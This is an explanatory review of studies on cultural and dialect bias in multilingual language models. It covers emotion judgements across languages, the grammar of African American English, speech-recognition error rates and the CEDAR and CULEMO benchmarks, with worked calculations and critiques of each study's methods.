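# Cultural and dialect bias in multilingual language models: emotion, speech recognition and toxicity detection

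## What is the difference between a multilingual model and a multicultural one?

A multilingual language model is trained on text or speech in many languages so that it can work in all of them. A multicultural model would also give answers that suit the people who speak those languages when the suitable answer differs between groups. Havaldar, Rai and colleagues (2023) tested how several models handled emotion and titled their paper *Multilingual Language Models are not Multicultural*. A related weakness is that models often do worse with dialects of a language that are scarce in their training data, such as African American English (AAE), which many African Americans use.

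In *Tears or Cheers?*, Dai, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked native speakers of several languages how they would feel exchanging cheek-to-cheek kisses in a scene where relatives meet after months apart and the women of the family greet each other this way. The majority answer was happiness in Arabic, Hindi and Swahili, and embarrassment in Chinese and Japanese, so the same scene has two right answers. Dialects can also express the same meaning in different forms. In an example from *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024), someone explains why it is a relief to wake from bad dreams. In African American English (AAE), the explanation is "they be feelin too real", and in Mainstream American English (MAE), the variety that US schools and media favour, it is "they feel too real".

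### How one model learns many languages

The model is trained on a very large collection of text, which doesn't need to include translations. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model repeatedly predicts hidden or upcoming tokens. After each wrong prediction, the training process slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve later predictions.

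In *Copy First, Translate Later*, Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on nine languages. English supplied half of the training text and the other eight languages 6.25% each. The researchers did not deliberately include translated text, though a little got in by accident. The model still learned to translate single words, with an average accuracy of 32.1% across 72 language pairs. At first it relied on copying, which works when two languages share a word but fails when they only seem to. For example, when asked to translate the German "irrtümlich" (mistaken) into French, it copied the opening letters and produced "irréparable". It began to translate pairs of words with no tokens in common only after training on about 11 billion tokens. Körner and colleagues attribute this later ability to concepts that the model represents similarly across languages.

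A model represents a word or sentence as a list of numbers, usually called an embedding. The numbers work like coordinates on a map with hundreds of dimensions. Words that people use in similar ways end up near each other, and in a multilingual model this tends to hold across languages too, so English "joy" and Spanish "alegría" can be neighbours. Researchers call this cross-lingual alignment (unrelated to aligning AI with human values). Some of it arises by itself, for instance because Wikipedia covers the same topics in many languages. Some developers also produce it deliberately by training a model to place an English sentence and its translation at the same point.

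Alignment lets a model apply what it learns from English to a language with little data. Suppose a company has ten thousand labelled customer complaints in English and none in Swahili. It trains a classifier on the embeddings of the English complaints. A Swahili complaint about a late parcel gets an embedding close to those of English complaints about late parcels, so the classifier gives it the same label despite having had no Swahili examples. This is called cross-lingual transfer, and it works well for complaints about late parcels.

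How much does a language gain from another? Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, ran 774 training experiments and scored pairs of languages. They first trained a model on the target language alone for *d* tokens (42 billion) and noted its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Then they counted the tokens, *b*, that a model trained half on the target and half on a second language needed to reach the same loss:

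transfer score = (2*d* − *b*) / *d*

If the two-language model needs 84 billion tokens, it has been trained on 42 billion in the target language, the second language has not helped, and the score is 0. If it needs only 63 billion, the score is (84 − 63) / 42 = 0.5. If it needs more than 84 billion, the second language is making the target language harder to learn.

English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 target languages, ahead of French (16) and Spanish (13). Sharing a writing system also helped, with same-script pairs averaging −0.23 against −0.39 for pairs with different scripts. Both averages are negative, so a typical pairing makes text prediction worse, and the clear gains are between related languages such as Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese. English gains less from other languages than they gain from it. These scores measure only text prediction, and a better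 score does not mean that what a model learned from English fits the lives of people who speak other languages.

Models described as "multilingual" are trained on very different mixtures of languages. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on a recent family of open-source models, says that multilingual text made up roughly 7% of the training mixture, across 17 languages. Among the models that *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) compares, BLOOM was trained on about 70% non-English data in 46 languages, and Qwen3 was trained on 119 languages and dialects in proportions that its developer has not disclosed.

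### A culture problem and a dialect problem

In the culture problem, the right answer changes while the content stays the same, most obviously with emotion. *CULEMO* (Belay, Haj Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) asked people in six countries how they would feel about 400 situations. The majority label for not tipping a waiter was guilt in the United States and Mexico, and neutral in Germany and the United Arab Emirates. Even the pairs of countries that agreed most gave the same label to only 55% of the situations, and Germany and India agreed on 29%. These figures overstate how much cultures differ in general, because the researchers chose situations likely to divide people. Dai and colleagues filtered their scenes in a similar way. The two datasets therefore show that such cases exist, but not how common they are in ordinary conversation.

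What counts as polite or offensive also varies between cultures. Hershcovich, Frank and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges and Strategies in Cross-Cultural NLP*, give the example of offering help. A Polish speaker can politely use an imperative, but English speakers in Anglo-Saxon cultures would find that rude and expect a question. A system that learned what counts as rude from English could therefore classify a polite Polish offer as rude.

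In the dialect problem, the meaning stays the same but the form changes, through grammar or spelling in writing and accent in speech. *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (2024), for example, provides a set of 1,216 reasoning prompts in both AAE and standard English. The answer to a sum does not depend on the asker's dialect, so a model that gets it right in one version and wrong in the other has made a mistake.

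A model should usually give the same answer whatever the dialect, but it should adapt its answer to the culture. A training method that makes representations more similar could therefore plausibly help with dialect while hurting with culture. Some tasks involve both problems. To judge whether a post is toxic, for example, a system has to parse the dialect and account for what the people in the conversation find offensive.

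### The grammar of African American English

AAE has rules, and a speaker can break them. Three features come up again and again in the research on language models.

- **Habitual "be".** "Sue be singing" means that Sue usually sings, and leaves open whether she is singing now. For something happening now, a speaker can say "Sue runnin". Both examples come from the APiCS's *Survey chapter* on AAE, part of a linguists' atlas of pidgin and creole languages, which also illustrates how fine the rules are. "Baptismal pools be behind the choir stands" is good AAE, because it describes a pattern across churches. The same sentence about one particular pool is ungrammatical, because a pool, once built, stays put and cannot recur.
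- **Absent copula.** The copula is the linking verb "be". In "He nice", AAE leaves out "is". According to ORAAL's *AAL Linguistic Patterns*, a University of Oregon guide with recorded examples, speakers can drop "is" and "are" but not "am", so "I coming over" is not AAE.
- **Negative concord.** "I ain't never had no money" contains three negative words and expresses a single negation: the speaker has never had any money. Many other vernacular varieties of English do the same.

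There are also sound patterns that matter for speech recognition. The last consonant of "risk" may disappear, and "ten" and "tin" may sound alike.

Not all African Americans use AAE, and some people who are not African American do. ORAAL's *What is African American Language?* describes it as a continuum on which few speakers use every feature, and lists its competing names: AAVE, Black English, Ebonics, African American Language. Early research concentrated on working-class men in cities. *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* (Cunningham, Adjagbodjou and colleagues, 2025), a review of 44 papers on speech technology, cites later work that found variation by gender, region and age. A dataset of tweets or interviews from one city covers only part of this range.

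### Why a variety of English belongs here

Developers count training data by language, so text in AAE is counted as English. A model may have been trained on trillions of English words but comparatively few in AAE. AAE is then in a similar position to a language with little data, and the model has to transfer what it learned from a language with much more. Conditions for this transfer are very good, because AAE and MAE share a script and most of their vocabulary. If it still goes wrong here, there is less reason to trust it between English and Amharic.

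The line between a language and a dialect is often political, and differences between dialects can affect how well a model works. Hershcovich and colleagues cite a model for Algerian Arabic that classified sentiment better than either a multilingual model or one for Arabic in general.

One has to be careful about what each study can show, because many of the systems are not multilingual.

| Systems | Training languages | Role in the research |
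|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, GPT-2, T5 | Chiefly English | Judgements about people who write AAE (Hofmann and colleagues); RoBERTa is also the English-only baseline for emotion (Havaldar and colleagues) |
| XLM-RoBERTa | Many | Emotion embeddings in four languages (Havaldar and colleagues) |
| GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | Many | Emotion across cultures (Havaldar and colleagues; Belay and colleagues); AAE, with English input only (Hofmann and colleagues) |
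| 17 models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Many | Emotion in seven languages (Dai and colleagues) |
| Speech recognisers in US English settings | English is the language under study | Transcription of AAE (Cunningham and colleagues) |

A failure of RoBERTa or GPT-2 on AAE is evidence about transfer within English and at most an analogy for transfer between languages. GPT-4 is multilingual, but a test that uses only English input doesn't measure how it performs in other languages.

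### Two ways of counting errors

Word error rate (WER) is the standard measure for speech recognition. It compares the machine's transcript with a correct one and counts the words that the machine substituted (*S*), deleted (*D*) or inserted (*I*), then divides by the number of words the person spoke (*N*):

WER = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

One of ORAAL's speakers says "they be bothering you while you try and do your work". If a speech recogniser returned "they bothering you while you try and to do you work", it would have deleted "be", inserted "to" and substituted "you" for "your". Three errors in 11 words give a word error rate of about 27%. The measure counts all three errors equally, although the extra "to" is harmless and the loss of "be" changes the meaning from a repeated annoyance to one that is happening now.

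For detectors of anger or toxicity, the more informative figure is often the false positive rate, the share of cases without the property that the system marks as having it. Suppose people label 200 posts and find 50 angry and 150 not angry. The detector catches 45 of the angry posts but also marks 30 of the others as angry. Its false positive rate is 30 / 150, or 20%. Its overall accuracy is (45 + 120) / 200, or 82.5%, which doesn't show that one in five calm posts gets the wrong label. If the false positive rate is 20% for posts in AAE and 10% for posts in MAE, calm posts in AAE are twice as likely to be marked as angry. The calculation also depends on the human labels. If the labellers mistake ordinary AAE for anger, the detector is scored as correct when it makes the same mistake.

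### Language, country and culture

Most studies use a stand-in for culture instead of measuring it directly. Havaldar and colleagues acknowledge that they equate language with culture, although people in Spain and Mexico both speak Spanish and live differently. Belay and colleagues pair each language with one country, using the United Arab Emirates for Arabic and Mexico for Spanish. Dai and colleagues group their labels by language, which hides any differences between Spanish speakers in different countries. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (Bagheri Nezhad, 2026), a synthesis of more than 50 papers, finds that researchers throughout the field approximate culture by country, by the language of the prompt, or by food, rituals and answers to values surveys.

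Language is an unreliable stand-in for culture. English serves many cultures, while the Nordic countries, as Hershcovich and colleagues note, share a fairly uniform culture across several languages. Models also do not reliably infer the country from the language. Belay and colleagues found that a question in Hindi or Amharic often got a less fitting answer than the same question with the country named. Some of the measured "cultural" error may therefore be a model's failure to guess which country the researchers had in mind, which a person answering in Spanish could not know for certain either.

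Still, language can reveal real differences between groups, even though it is a crude stand-in for culture. When majorities of Arabic and Japanese speakers label the same greeting differently, the two groups differ in some way, though "Arabic culture" is far too broad a name for that difference and it would be a mistake to apply the name to each individual. AAE needs the same care, because dialect and race are not interchangeable. Comparing Black with white speakers measures something different from comparing AAE with MAE sentences, since some Black Americans speak MAE and most AAE speakers shift along the continuum between the two.

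## What did the first tests of emotion inside multilingual models find?

Havaldar and colleagues tested whether multilingual models are also multicultural by studying how they handle emotion in English, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese. They examined embeddings from XLM-RoBERTa, which Facebook released in 2019 and trained on 100 languages, and concluded that its representations of emotion were "Anglocentric". They also examined text from OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and concluded that it followed Western norms even when the prompt was in another language. Newer models have since replaced all four, so the results describe the technology of early 2023. The researchers' proposed explanation, that cross-lingual alignment may erase differences between cultures, is more general.

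### Comparing emotions in two models

Researchers can compare how two models represent emotions by measuring the distances between phrases within each model. If "I feel joy" is close to "I feel happiness" and far from "I feel anger" in both models, then both represent joy similarly. Comparing the embeddings number by number is meaningless because each training run gives the coordinates different meanings. The 40th number in one model's embedding of "joy" doesn't correspond to the 40th number in the other's.

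Suppose three models give these invented distances from "I feel joy" to three other phrases:

| | I feel happiness | I feel sadness | I feel anger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | 8 | 11 |
| Model B | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| Model C | 30 | 10 | 20 |

The Pearson correlation between two lists of distances, *a* and *b*, with means *ā* and *b̄*, is

*r* = Σ(*a* − *ā*)(*b* − *b̄*) / √(Σ(*a* − *ā*)² × Σ(*b* − *b̄*)²)

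Model A's distances average 7, with deviations from the mean of −5, 1 and 4. Model B's distances average 30, with deviations of −20, 10 and 10. Multiplying the deviations in pairs and adding the products gives 100 + 10 + 40 = 150, and dividing by √(42 × 600) gives a correlation of about 0.94. Model B's distances are all much larger than Model A's, but this doesn't lower the correlation, which depends only on the pattern of the distances. Model C, where joy is closest to sadness, has a correlation of −0.65 with Model A.

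Havaldar and colleagues compared how two models represent emotions, using a list of 271 English emotion words. For each word, they averaged the embeddings of "I feel" and "I am" phrases and measured the distances to the other emotions. They then correlated the two models' distances for each word and averaged the correlations over all 271 words. For the other languages, they machine-translated the phrases and asked native speakers to check some of them. To compare English with Spanish, they correlated the distances from "joy" to other English emotions with the distances from "alegría" to other Spanish ones. This correlation shows whether the two words have the same neighbours at similar relative distances, but not how far "joy" is from "alegría".

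| Language | Single-language model vs multilingual | Similarity to English, separate models | Similarity to English, inside the multilingual model | Multilingual model with explicit alignment vs without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.758 | – | – | 0.483 |
| Spanish | 0.318 | 0.222 | 0.628 | 0.280 |
| Chinese | 0.378 | 0.213 | 0.437 | 0.102 |
| Japanese | 0.332 | 0.055 | 0.485 | 0.332 |

English emotions keep much of their arrangement in the multilingual model, XLM-RoBERTa, while those of the other languages change a lot. The other languages also resemble English far more in XLM-RoBERTa than in separate models. The researchers concluded that multilingual training had anchored the other languages to English. Individual emotions vary widely, with a standard deviation of 0.36 around the English–Spanish average of 0.628.

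### Two kinds of alignment

The alignment that the researchers blame can be explicit or implicit. Developers write explicit alignment into the training objective. Reimers and Gurevych (2020), in *Making Monolingual Sentence Embeddings Multilingual using Knowledge Distillation*, start with a "teacher" model that produces good embeddings of English sentences. They then train a multilingual "student" on pairs made up of an English sentence *s* and its translation *t*, to minimise

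(*T*(*s*) − *S*(*s*))² + (*T*(*s*) − *S*(*t*))²

Here *T* is the teacher's embedding and *S* is the student's. The sum is zero only when the student gives both sentences the same embedding that the teacher gave the English one. The training target is therefore always the English embedding, and the formula doesn't reward the student for preserving a difference between the two sentences. Havaldar and colleagues give the example of "I feel frustrated", which has a direct Chinese translation that a Chinese speaker might not choose in the same situation.

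The last column of the table shows that explicit alignment changed the other languages more than it changed English. The researchers took this as a failure to preserve those languages' structure, but a low correlation with the unaligned model is not evidence of harm, because that model was weak to begin with. Reimers and Gurevych also tested how well embeddings matched human labels of how similar two sentences are. Unaligned XLM-RoBERTa scored 51.8 out of 100 on Spanish pairs, and a version aligned to a teacher trained on paraphrases scored 86.3. The larger change in the other languages may therefore have been an improvement, though the test sentences were not specifically about emotion, so these scores can't confirm it.

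Implicit alignment happens without any such objective. Havaldar and colleagues attribute it to the matching topics in sources such as Wikipedia, but this explanation doesn't fit XLM-RoBERTa very well. Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues report in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (2019) that they trained it on Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages, without paired translations.

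Matching topics in the training text also seem to matter less than sharing parts of the model between languages. Wu, Conneau and colleagues (2019), in *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models*, trained models on two languages at a time, taught them a reasoning task in English and tested them in the other language. Replacing the second language's Wikipedia text with general web text lowered accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points. Giving each language its own word embeddings and its own first six of eight layers lowered it by 29.6 points. A model with limited capacity can apparently save space by using the same internal structure for similar meanings, even without matching articles.

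### Other explanations for the numbers

Different teams built the single-language models, using different training data. The English one learned from books, Wikipedia, news and web pages, but the Spanish one only from web pages. Havaldar and colleagues acknowledge these differences and argue that studying models people actually used was more useful than building a matched set. Still, the differences complicate the result. Several of the people who built English RoBERTa also built XLM-RoBERTa, and XLM-RoBERTa's training data included 300.8 GiB of English text, against 46.9 to 69.3 GiB for each of the other three languages. Either fact could make English look unusually stable.

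A useful control would have been to train two models on the same language from different random starting points and see how closely they agree. Wu and colleagues included such a pair in their comparison. They also trained single-language models with one common recipe and found that, after some normalisation, rotating an English model lined it up quite well with a French or Chinese one. Rotation leaves distances unchanged, so models that match after a rotation should also score well on a distance-based measure. The very low similarities between Havaldar and colleagues' separate models may therefore have a lot to do with how the teams built them.

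The separate models' similarity to English also depends on the distance measure. With cosine distance, which compares the directions of embeddings and ignores their lengths, it became negative (−0.219 for Spanish, −0.223 for Chinese and −0.05 for Japanese). The figures for the multilingual model barely changed, so similarity to English was still higher there than in the separate models.

In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found another weakness in both kinds of distance, which is that between one and five "rogue" dimensions can dominate them. When they removed three of the 768 dimensions in RoBERTa's final layer and recalculated the similarities between pairs of words, the new values explained only 30% of the variation in the old ones. XLM-RoBERTa is even more lopsided. A single dimension supplies about 90% of the average cosine similarity between random words in both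 English and Spanish, according to *An Isotropy Analysis in the Multilingual BERT Embedding Space* (2021). *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models* (2023) found that some of these dimensions make models worse at matching sentences across languages.

A rogue dimension can distort ordinary distances if its value varies between phrases, whereas a constant value would cancel out. Timkey and van Schijndel found that rogue dimensions are related to punctuation and to a word's position in the text. If one also tracked phrase length, English and Spanish distances could correlate simply because phrases that are longer in one language tend to be longer in the other. The remedy is to standardise each dimension by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, but Havaldar and colleagues don't report doing so.

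Translation is another problem. The 271 English words produced only 247 different translations in Spanish, 210 in Chinese and 246 in Japanese. When two English emotions get the same Chinese translation, the distance between them in Chinese is zero in any model. Awkward translations may also have less stable embeddings than natural English phrases, which would exaggerate the contrast between English and the other languages. Translation errors alone can't explain why similarity to English rises in the multilingual model, since the researchers used the same phrases in both settings. But because the list starts from English, it leaves out any emotion that English has no word for.

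### How different are emotions across cultures?

Whether similarity to English is a fault depends on how similar emotions are across cultures. One long-standing view in psychology is that all humans share a small set of basic emotions, such as anger, fear and sadness, and recognise them in each other's faces. The opposing view is that people construct their emotions using concepts learned from their culture.

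*Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure* (2019) compared 2,474 spoken languages by looking at which emotion concepts share a word. These patterns varied significantly between language families and were more similar in families that were geographically closer. But every family distinguished emotions mainly by valence (how pleasant they are) and arousal (physiological activation). Fear and excitement, for example, are both high in arousal but differ in valence.

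A multilingual model should therefore arrange emotions in partly similar ways across languages. Some later work suggests that the shared part is meaningful. *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used internal features from Gemma 2 and Llama 3 to predict people's ratings of valence and arousal for 13,915 English and 11,310 Chinese words. The features shared by English and Chinese emotions predicted the ratings about as well as the full set. Predictions also carried over from one language to the other, though less accurately than within a language.

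*Emotions Where Art Thou* (Reichman, Avsian and Heck, 2025) likewise found that Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and Ministral represented labelled emotions in much the same way in English and non-English text. But labels as broad as "joy" and "anger" can't show whether a model has kept the finer differences that concerned Havaldar and colleagues.

The comparison of embeddings shows that XLM-RoBERTa arranged translated emotion phrases more similarly across languages than this particular set of separate models did, but not whether it erased real cultural differences. Testing that would require asking Spanish, Chinese and Japanese speakers how closely related the emotions are and comparing their answers with the model's distances.

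### Pride and shame

The other tests used a more specific prediction about the United States and Japan. Psychologists describe American culture as individualistic, emphasising personal independence, and Japanese culture as collectivistic, emphasising the group more. *Displaying pride* reports that people across cultures recognise pride, but that members of more collectivistic cultures find it less desirable. According to the review *Understanding shame, guilt, embarrassment and pride*, people in East Asia express shame more often and more constructively, in ways that support social harmony.

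These generalisations have limits. *Individual Pride and Collective Pride* points out that an influential study that found less pride in collectivistic cultures asked only about personal achievements, and people may feel differently about the success of their family or team. Collectivism also does not always go with emotional restraint. Psychologists class Latin American culture as collectivistic too, but in an earlier survey of 598 people, which Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues (2026) draw on in *Expressing Social Emotions*, Latin Americans reported expressing emotions more strongly overall than European Americans did.

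Havaldar and colleagues first looked for the difference between the United States and Japan in the embeddings. To do so they constructed a valence–arousal plane, a kind of map with unpleasant to pleasant along one axis and calm to agitated along the other. They averaged the embeddings of five positive emotions, such as "happy" and "delighted", and five negative ones, such as "miserable" and "afraid". The valence axis *V* is the first average minus the second. If *m* is the midpoint between them, the valence of a phrase with embedding *x* is

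valence = (*x* − *m*) · *V*

scaled so that the two averages sit at +1 and −1. The dot stands for multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. They built the arousal axis in the same way from words such as "alarmed" and "sleepy", and corrected for the fact that the two axes were not at right angles. The six basic emotions appeared roughly where psychologists would put them, which is some evidence that the method works.

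They then placed "I am proud" and "I am ashamed" on the map in English and Japanese. They expected English pride to be more positive and higher in arousal than Japanese pride, and English shame to be more negative than Japanese shame. Both differences in valence appeared but were slight, and the difference in arousal did not appear. The result was the same with and without explicit alignment, and the researchers called it inconclusive. The prediction is also a little uncertain, because surveys of how often people express pride, or how much they approve of it, don't determine exactly where "I am proud" should be on the map.

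### What GPT-3 expected people to feel

The next test used the probabilities that GPT-3 assigns to upcoming tokens. Havaldar and colleagues wrote six scenarios, such as receiving an award in front of coworkers, and ended each one with "proud", "happy", "ashamed" or "embarrassed". They added up the logarithms of the token probabilities in the final sentence, so a sum closer to zero means a more likely sentence. If GPT-3 reflected the cultural difference, the pride words should have been more likely in English and the shame words more likely in Japanese.

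The first tests found no consistent pattern. In the award scenario, "proud" scored higher in Japanese (−14.2) than in English (−17.8), and "embarrassed" scored higher in English (−23.9) than in Japanese (−27.8). Both results contradicted the prediction, but the result for "ashamed" agreed with it.

Sums like these are hard to compare between languages because every extra token lowers the total, and the same sentence can need more tokens in one language than in another. Subtracting the score for "ashamed" from the score for "proud" within each language gives a fairer comparison, although the lengths of the two words still affect it somewhat. In the award scenario, the score for "proud" is higher by 7.1 in English and by 8.3 in Japanese. Its lead is also larger in Japanese in the other two scenarios about the speaker's own success, contrary to the prediction, but larger in English in all three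 scenarios about someone else's. The finding of no consistent pattern therefore still holds. Six scenarios are limited evidence for the researchers' broader suggestion that GPT-3 lacked knowledge of the norms around pride and shame.

### Answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Finally, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 how they would feel in 19 situations where psychologists expect cultures to differ, such as when guests keep their shoes on in the house. To indicate the culture, some prompts gave country context in English, with a sentence such as "You live in China." Others were in-language prompts, which asked the question in a language such as Chinese without naming a country. Eight volunteers, two for each language, rated from 1 to 7 how much they would expect each answer from a native speaker.

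Answers in the English setting got the highest ratings. For Chinese and Japanese, in-language prompts produced less fitting answers than English prompts that named the country. In one example, GPT-4 had to describe how it would feel about confronting a friend in the friend's home. It said it would be nervous and anxious when told in English that it lived in Japan, but when asked in Japanese, it said the experience would be fun and exciting and would deepen the friendship.

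This may partly be a translation problem. The Japanese prompt used the word *taiketsu*, which can mean a showdown or a contest, and GPT-4's answer would suit two friends about to play a game. It would also be an odd answer for an American who has to confront a friend. The volunteers rated only how well each answer suited their own language and culture, so their ratings don't show whether an answer that doesn't fit Japan is a Western one.

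The ranking of languages is weak evidence because each language had only two raters, so one strict rater could shift its average. The correlation between the two raters ranged from 0.547 to 0.900, but raters can agree closely on which answers are better and still both be strict. The comparison between the two kinds of prompt is stronger evidence because the same people rated both. It is still flawed because one kind of prompt produced answers in English and the other in the local language, and a single score covered both how natural the wording was and how appropriate the emotion was. The safest conclusion is that these two models did not reliably adapt their answers to the culture associated with the question's language, at least in Chinese and Japanese.

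Bhattacharyya and colleagues found something similar with six newer models and Spanish. When the models played people from Mexico and Chile, English prompts brought them closer to the survey answers than Spanish prompts did. But the models also got European Americans wrong, in a way that a simple bias towards Western norms would not produce. All six had European Americans express emotions that connect people, such as friendliness, more strongly than self-assertive ones, such as pride, while the survey had found the opposite.

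## How well do recent models judge what people in different countries feel?

The first tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used 19 situations and two raters per language. Later datasets cover hundreds or thousands of situations and have more raters for each one. *Tears or Cheers?* (Dai and colleagues, July 2026) uses CEDAR, a dataset of 1,566 short scenes in each of seven languages, or 10,962 items in total. Pictures accompany 400 of the scenes, and the rest are text only. At least five native speakers of each language chose one of 14 emotions for every scene, and the majority choice became the correct answer for that language.

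Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of the 17 models tested, got fewer than half of the text-only scenes right. Its published average is 47.3%, although its scores in the seven languages average 48.5%. Random guessing would get about 7% right.

### Choosing scenes that divide people

Dai and colleagues used GPT-4.5 to turn statements about customs and everyday ethics from existing collections into about 42,000 short stories, each with a question about how someone in the story feels. Llama 3.3 rewrote the stories in the second person and removed words that gave the emotion away. Then Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.5 guessed the emotion while posing as native speakers of each language. The researchers dropped a scene if the three models all disagreed within a language, or if their majority guess was the same in every language. They sorted the remaining 7,000 or so into groups of similar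 scenes and kept the one in each group whose guessed emotions differed most. GPT-4.5 translated these from English into the other six languages, and then people labeled them.

People therefore decided the right answers, but only for scenes that the three models had selected. A scene was dropped if all three models missed a real difference between cultures. Scenes that everyone would feel the same about were also dropped, though keeping them would probably have raised the models' scores.

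Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash helped to choose the scenes and were also among the 17 models tested. It is unclear whether this raised or lowered their scores, because the filter favours scenes where their answers reflected a real cultural difference, but also scenes where their answers varied arbitrarily between languages.

The translations seem good. Native speakers rated 100 of them and gave average scores of 9.16 out of 10 for keeping the details and 9.36 for fluency. But the English version is the original, which may make it a little easier for reasons unrelated to culture.

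### Scores by language

The table covers four of the models and gives the percentage of text-only scenes each one got right. The last column gives the score a program would get by always giving the most common label for each language.

| Language | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3-Omni-Flash | Same answer every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 57.5 | 53.7 | 61.8 | 52.4 | 22.6 (contentment) |
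| Spanish | 53.0 | 44.6 | 33.6 | 46.6 | 22.4 (contentment) |
| Arabic | 51.5 | 46.6 | 49.7 | 38.1 | 22.0 (contentment) |
| Hindi | 51.3 | 47.5 | 44.0 | 43.9 | 16.9 (relief) |
| Swahili | 46.5 | 50.4 | 38.3 | 9.9 | 18.2 (happiness) |
| Chinese | 43.1 | 40.3 | 47.5 | 36.6 | 21.3 (embarrassment) |
| Japanese | 36.3 | 43.0 | 29.6 | 29.4 | 28.0 (embarrassment) |

Fifteen of the 17 models did best in English. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest English score, but in Japanese it scored only slightly higher than a program that always answers "embarrassment". This baseline is harder to beat than random guessing, but the comparison isn't fair because the program would have to know the labels in advance.

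Dai and colleagues conclude that models have not learned enough about how people outside the West feel, especially people whose languages have little training data. The table only partly supports this, because Claude did worse in Spanish than in Swahili, and Swahili was GPT-4o's second-best language.

Several other models scored well below 18.2% in Swahili, the accuracy they would have got by always answering "happiness". MiniCPM-V 4.5 scored 7.6%, Qwen3-Omni-Flash 9.9% and InternVL 3.5 11.1%. Scores this low suggest that the models had trouble with the language itself, apart from any difficulty with the culture. But *What Aggregate Accuracy Hides*, which tested four models on CEDAR in six languages, found that similarly low Swahili scores can come from very different kinds of mistake. It proposes two measures to use alongside average accuracy. The Cultural Inequity Score measures how far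 a model's failures are concentrated in particular languages, and the Emotion-Stratified Gap measures how much accuracy on a single emotion varies between cultures.

In all four models the largest gap was for happiness, although the models recognised happiness relatively well on average. One possible reason is that Swahili speakers chose happiness for 212 of CEDAR's 1,166 texts and Spanish speakers for only 55. A model that names happiness equally often in both languages will either miss it in Swahili or see too much of it in Spanish. Across all seven languages, GPT-4o named happiness 1.85 times as often as people did. This would lower its score least in Swahili, which may partly explain why it scored high there.

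*What Aggregate Accuracy Hides* also found that a model designed for multilingual use had a lower inequity score than a larger general-purpose model, despite being less accurate overall. Dai and colleagues praise the more even performance of the Aya models, which their developer optimised for many languages. But a model can perform evenly and still score low in every language. Aya-Vision-8B scored between 36.0% and 46.0% in the six languages it supports. Gemini 2.5 Flash was less even, but it beat Aya-Vision-8B in five of those languages and was only 1.5 points behind in Japanese, so most users would be better off with Gemini.

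### Too much anger, too little embarrassment

Dai and colleagues also sorted the 14 emotions into four groups by valence and arousal, and compared how often models and people chose emotions from each group. A model's bias towards a group is the share of scenes where it chose an emotion from that group, minus the share where people did. If people choose an unpleasant, high-arousal emotion for 15% of scenes and a model does so for 25%, the model's bias towards that group is +10 percentage points.

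Most models favoured high-arousal emotions. On the text-only scenes, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias of +10.6 points towards unpleasant high-arousal emotions, mainly because it named anger 2.8 times as often as people did. GPT-4o had a bias of +14.2 points towards pleasant high-arousal emotions, mainly happiness. All 17 models chose embarrassment too rarely.

Models' underuse of unpleasant low-arousal labels matters most in Japanese. Native speakers gave one of the two such labels, embarrassment or sadness, to 34% of the Japanese texts, and models typically used them about 20 percentage points less often. This shortfall could account for much of the models' weakness in Japanese.

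The apparent bias towards high-arousal emotions depends on how the researchers classified embarrassment. They counted it as low-arousal, although it can make people blush and their hearts race. Counting it as high-arousal would cut GPT-4o's overall bias from about 12 points to under 6, based on a calculation from the published counts. Some of the apparent neglect of calm feelings is therefore neglect of embarrassment in particular.

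### How high could a score go?

A model that always predicted the majority label would score 100%, but no model could reliably do this, because the majority in a group of five people is partly a matter of luck. Suppose 60% of Japanese speakers would feel embarrassed in a scene and 40% would feel content. The chance that at least three of five randomly chosen speakers say "content" is

10 × 0.4³ × 0.6² + 5 × 0.4⁴ × 0.6 + 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.32

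A model that perfectly predicted what Japanese speakers feel would answer "embarrassment", and that answer would be scored wrong on CEDAR about 32% of the time. This hardly ever happens when nearly everyone agrees on the emotion.

Disagreement was common, and 6,477 of the 8,162 text-only items had a valid minority label. To check the labels, Dai and colleagues had two additional native speakers per language label 100 texts each. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect), ranged from 0.79 in Arabic to 0.93 in Spanish. The Japanese figure of 0.88 would correspond to agreement on roughly nine texts in ten if the statistic counted all disagreements equally. The F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was lower, from 0.65 in Hindi to 0.81 in English. The realistic ceiling is therefore uncertain, but native speakers clearly do much better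 than 47%.

The researchers also tried counting an answer as correct if it matched either of the two most common labels. GPT-4o then had an F1 score of 0.76 in English and 0.59 in Japanese, and they concluded that the gap between languages persists. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a smaller gap, with scores of 0.63 and 0.58. F1 and accuracy aren't directly comparable, but many of Claude's Japanese answers that were initially marked wrong seem to be ones that a minority of Japanese speakers had also given.

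### The language of the question and the name of the country

Belay and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and earlier on CuLEmo's 400 questions, in six languages. The possible answers were joy, fear, sadness, anger, guilt and neutral. They prompted the models both in English and in the language being tested, with and without naming the country, and they recommend asking in English and naming the country.

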